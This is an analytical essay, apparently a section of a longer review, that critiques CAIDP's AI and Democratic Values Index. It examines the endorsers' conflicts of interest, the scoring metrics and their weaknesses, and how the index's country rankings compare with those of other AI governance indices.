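The most prominent endorsements come from senior figures at UNESCO and the Council of Europe, two organizations whose norms are part of the grading. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, called the edition published in 2024 an "essential tool". In the same statement, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy published, she wrote that UNESCO was "proud to partner with CAIDP". Alain Berset, the secretary general of the Council of Europe, has called the report "a trusted global reference", according to Rotenberg.

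Berset's and Ramos's praise may well be sincere, but neither is a disinterested judge. At the launch of the 2026 edition, CAIDP gave Berset one of its AI Policy Leader Awards and launched a body called ShadowC20 with Ramos as honorary chair. The grading also helps their organisations, since countries earn points for signing the Council of Europe's treaty and for carrying out UNESCO's Recommendation.

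Two people, Wonki Min and Oreste Pollicino, endorsed the 2023 edition on CAIDP's website. Both had been on the research team for the first edition. Min also sat on CAIDP's board from 2021 to 2023, according to CAIDP, but it listed only his university beside his endorsement. The World Privacy Forum was more open when it commended the Index in 2022, disclosing that its director, Pam Dixon, had contributed to both editions.

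Praise from Edward Santow in Sydney and Justin Longo in Regina, Canada, carries more weight because neither academic is on CAIDP's lists of directors and staff. Santow recommended the report for understanding developments in particular countries, and Longo valued the country reports as case studies, but neither mentioned the scores.

### Use by lawmakers, researchers and the press

The clearest evidence of the Index in a legislature is on the Utah legislature's website, which hosts the executive summary of the 2023 edition. The summary contains nothing specific to Utah. Somebody evidently wanted lawmakers to see it, but it is unknown whether any of them read it.

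Researchers have used the Index as data. For example, the 2026 study of twenty middle-power jurisdictions used its score out of 12. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) compares it with eight other indices. The journalist Whitford called it "prominent", and a Herald Business columnist used its tiers to discuss whether Korea should sign the AI treaty. The Center for AI and Digital Policy claims that policymakers also use the Index, but gives no examples.

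Evidence that the Index has affected policy is missing. In a later endorsement, Min credited it with contributing to AI policies around the world, but did not name one. In his 2026 slides, Rotenberg lists achievements of civil society groups, which kept private companies within the scope of the AI treaty and filed complaints that led data protection authorities to open investigations. But those results came from lobbying and legal complaints. He claims only that the Index supplies independent data for holding governments to account.

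The Index's influence on governments would be hard to prove, because a government that signs a treaty after a poor score may have planned to sign anyway. CAIDP has urged Korea to sign the AI treaty. If Korea signs and its ministers cite the ranking, that would be much better evidence of influence than any endorsement.

Influence of this kind is not always good. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, warns that governments "invest for the index" by publishing glossy strategies or setting up showcase institutions. He was writing about other AI indices, but the risk applies to any ranking where some points are easy to earn.

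### Points for promises

Published criticism of the Index appears sparse. Puerta Pereira counts its rights-based approach as a strength and lists one limitation, that it may overlook technical or sectoral aspects of AI. Some of CAIDP's reviewers asked for closer treatment of human rights. The other objections below come from analysis of CAIDP's documents, so CAIDP has had little opportunity to answer them directly.

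The most serious objection is that governments earn points for words. Puerta Pereira's list of the 2025 metrics makes it possible to count those points. The list also shows that the AI treaty was already a metric that year and that metric 8 still covered fairness and related goals, so the second "public participation" in Rotenberg's slides is almost certainly a mistake.

| What earns the point | Metrics | Number |
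|---|---|---|
| Endorsing an international norm | 1, 3, 10, 12 | 4 |
| Naming goals in a national AI policy | 8 | 1 |
| Implementing an international norm | 2, 4, 11 | 3 |
| Domestic procedures, institutions and legal rights | 5, 6, 7, 9 | 4 |

A government could therefore earn five of the twelve points, enough for Tier IV in 2020, without changing how anyone uses AI.

The United States is an example of this problem. Rotenberg says that the Trump administration has stopped engaging with the AI treaty and has "effectively abandoned" its international commitments. But the country is still a signatory, so it presumably keeps the full point on metric 10.

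Outside evidence suggests that promises are a poor guide to practice. The Global Center on AI Governance announced the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, a rival survey with a similar focus on human rights, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. It reported that laws, strategies and global commitments were spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools needed to protect rights.

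CAIDP's best reply is that it saw this problem from the start. In the 2020 preface, Rotenberg hoped that separate grades for endorsement and implementation would lead others to look at the gap between what countries say and what they do. He now defends the Index by saying it relies on "objective, verifiable actions". A signature fits that description, and campaigners can hold a government to it. In May 2025 the Index's editor and her colleague wrote in Tech Policy Press that implementation and enforcement remained the key challenges.

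This reply works for the individual metrics but less well for the total score, where a country can make up for a point it missed on practice with one it earned by signing a commitment. CAIDP could fix this fairly easily by publishing separate subtotals for commitments and practice.

### Grading countries on norms that CAIDP promotes

CAIDP campaigned for the AI treaty before grading countries on it. By January 2023 it had contributed to the Council of Europe's work on AI for more than two years, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). That month it protested, with AlgorithmWatch and two other groups, when the Council's AI committee shut civil society organisations out of the drafting group. The Index and the treaty campaign were closely linked. According to CAIDP's staff profile *Karine Caunes*, Caunes was in charge of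 the Index and had also been CAIDP's lead negotiator in the treaty talks.

I think this conflict of interest affects the choice of metric much more than the grades. CAIDP cannot change the public record of which countries have signed, and Rotenberg describes the campaign openly in the same slides as the ranking. The treaty also reflects much more than CAIDP's own preferences. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other countries, and governments got exemptions that campaigners disliked. Civil society groups warned in 2023 that a national security exemption could help authoritarian governments, but the final text does not require countries to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and the Index still gives them the full point for signing.

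The treaty is at least a better standard than the Social Contract, which CAIDP's own hosts had announced. But CAIDP still decides which international agreements count, so a government that prefers binding national law to the treaty loses a point for disagreeing with CAIDP about the best instrument.

The 2023 rule that rewards four countries for helping to develop the OECD AI Principles is harder to defend. These governments did practical work, such as Canada's directive on automated decisions. If that work justifies the mark, any country that has done as much should get it too.

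CAIDP could now assess countries more evenly by drawing on a 2023 OECD review of the national strategies, oversight bodies and regulations they were using to implement the principles. The review covers initiatives reported to the OECD's own policy observatory, so it may favor governments that report a lot. CAIDP would need to check the material, but it could at least apply the same criteria to all 90 countries.

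### Human rights and Freedom House

On metric 4, implementation of the Universal Declaration, CAIDP adopts Freedom House's judgement. This lets any reader check the grade, spares trainees from having to sum up a country's entire human rights record, and limits CAIDP's room to favour a government it likes.

The drawback of using Freedom House status as a metric is that it has little to do with AI. It reflects political rights and civil liberties in general, so a Free country could expand facial recognition considerably and keep its Y. Any bias or mistake in Freedom House's ratings also carries over to the Index, although it can affect only one of the twelve points.

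Several reviewers of the 2023 edition wanted it to cover human rights in more detail. There were also requests for more on AI in immigration and criminal justice, where an AI system can cause someone to lose their liberty or their right to stay in a country. CAIDP promised to address these topics in the next edition, but its summary of changes for that edition mentions none of them. Puerta Pereira's 2025 list has the same two metrics on the Universal Declaration as before. CAIDP may have expanded the country chapters, but the requests did not lead to a new metric.

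### Coarse grades and trainee graders

The scoring rules allow only 25 totals, so ties among 90 countries are unavoidable. Countries with very different records can also get the same P, as nearly every country did for implementing the OECD AI Principles in 2020. And because the metrics have equal weight, endorsing the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights adds as much to a country's score as setting up an independent agency to oversee AI.

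The alternative is a more elaborate scale, like that of the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI. Its researchers scored each country on 19 themes, such as children's rights and public procurement. For each theme, they assessed government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state groups separately. They then adjusted the results with a coefficient based on other data and gave the three parts different weights. This captures much more than a Y, P or N, but an outsider would struggle to recalculate it. Anyone can add up CAIDP's codes and find the errors in the 2020 totals, and the country chapters contain the detail that the codes leave out.

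A separate worry is who assigns the codes. CAIDP described the contributors to the edition published in 2024 as "AI policy experts", and Puerta Pereira writes of "expert assessments". Rotenberg describes the 2026 team more precisely, as over 1,400 researchers trained through the AI Policy Clinic. Some may well be experts, but many are students who contribute as part of their course.

In CAIDP's favour, experienced team members supervise the trainees, and its website invites corrections. But CAIDP has not published a measure of reliability. With more than a thousand contributors, it has enough people to grade ten countries twice and report how often the results agree.

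### No metric for the most capable AI systems

None of the twelve metrics measures whether a government can test the most capable AI systems, or respond if one causes serious harm. The closest are metric 7, on independent oversight, and metric 2, on the OECD AI Principles, which include safety. Metric 12 covers a resolution on generative AI, but that resolution comes from privacy regulators.

CAIDP clearly cares about AI safety. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher well known for his work on the subject, sits on its board, and it gave one of its 2026 awards to Yoshua Bengio, another leading voice on AI risk. Rotenberg lists the AI Safety Institute among Britain's strengths and the end of federal safety research programmes among America's failings, although it is unclear which metrics these affect. CAIDP also recommends a "Termination Obligation", but does not grade countries on whether they have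 one. The obligation comes from the idea in the Universal Guidelines that people may have to shut down a system they can no longer control.

The likely defence is that the Index is about democratic values and that very few of the 90 countries develop such systems. A metric on developers would distinguish only a handful of governments. But residents of every country may use these systems or be affected by them, so CAIDP could ask whether a government has access to safety testing and a plan for serious incidents. Its competitors cover some of this topic. The Global Index on Responsible AI has a theme on safety, accuracy and reliability, and Oxford Insights, a firm that works with governments on AI, now assesses how they monitor new risks to national safety and security.

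### How other indices rank the same countries

Of the nine indices in Puerta Pereira's comparison, only CAIDP's and the Global Index on Responsible AI deal mainly with governance and responsibility. He notes that the Global Index measures stated commitments and policies rather than actual AI deployment, which is also true of much of CAIDP's Index. Its publisher worked with a network of 135 regional experts on the 2026 edition, according to African Wireless Comms (2026).

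Two other rankings are useful comparisons because they are meant to measure different things. The Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) is meant to measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) based their *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* on the principle that a country's governance should match its level of AI development. They work mostly at research institutes in Beijing, with funding from a national Chinese science programme and the city's science commission.

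| Index and edition | Compiled by | What it measures | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Democratic Values Index, 2026 | CAIDP and its clinic participants | Government policy against human rights, democratic values and the rule of law | 90 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 | Global Center on AI Governance and regional experts | Progress on responsible AI, with a focus on human rights | 135 |
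| AGILE Index, 2025 | Zeng and colleagues | AI development, and the setting, tools and results of AI governance | 40 |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | Iida and colleagues | Capacity to use AI for public benefit, including infrastructure and resilience | 195 |

Indices built for such different purposes often score countries differently. Levy Yeyati calculated the correlations between the scores of five AI and digital indices, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.47, and it fell to 0.33 when he added the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI. The latter had a negative correlation, of −0.44, with Stanford's measure of AI activity. Differences in timing and in the countries covered explain part of these low correlations. He did not include CAIDP's Index, but since its subject is closest to that of the Global Index on Responsible AI, it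 would probably also correlate poorly with rankings of AI capacity.

China's position depends heavily on the index. CAIDP puts it in Tier IV, the second lowest. Iida and colleagues rank it 8th of 195 countries, and Zeng and colleagues rank it first of 40. A Chinese research centre's index, released in July 2026, ranks it second to the United States, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

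Much of the gap comes from what each team counts. One of the four parts of the AGILE Index covers research, infrastructure and industry, which CAIDP leaves out on purpose. Zeng and colleagues also credited China with "more consistent and stable" governance policies. CAIDP instead gives points for independent oversight and public participation, which a government can lack and still be consistent.

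The teams also treat secrecy differently. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is probably higher than 8th, because limited transparency hides some of what its government does. CAIDP treats secrecy itself as a failing, since public access to policy documents is one of its metrics.

Chinese state funding may have played a part in the AGILE result, but the same index ranked the United States above China a year earlier. Zeng and colleagues say the two swapped places mainly because the United States had become more lenient on AI legislation, and they give the repeal of President Biden's executive order as an example. Rotenberg cites the same repeal to explain the American fall to Tier III. Iida and colleagues kept the United States in first place because of its companies, research institutions and computing power.
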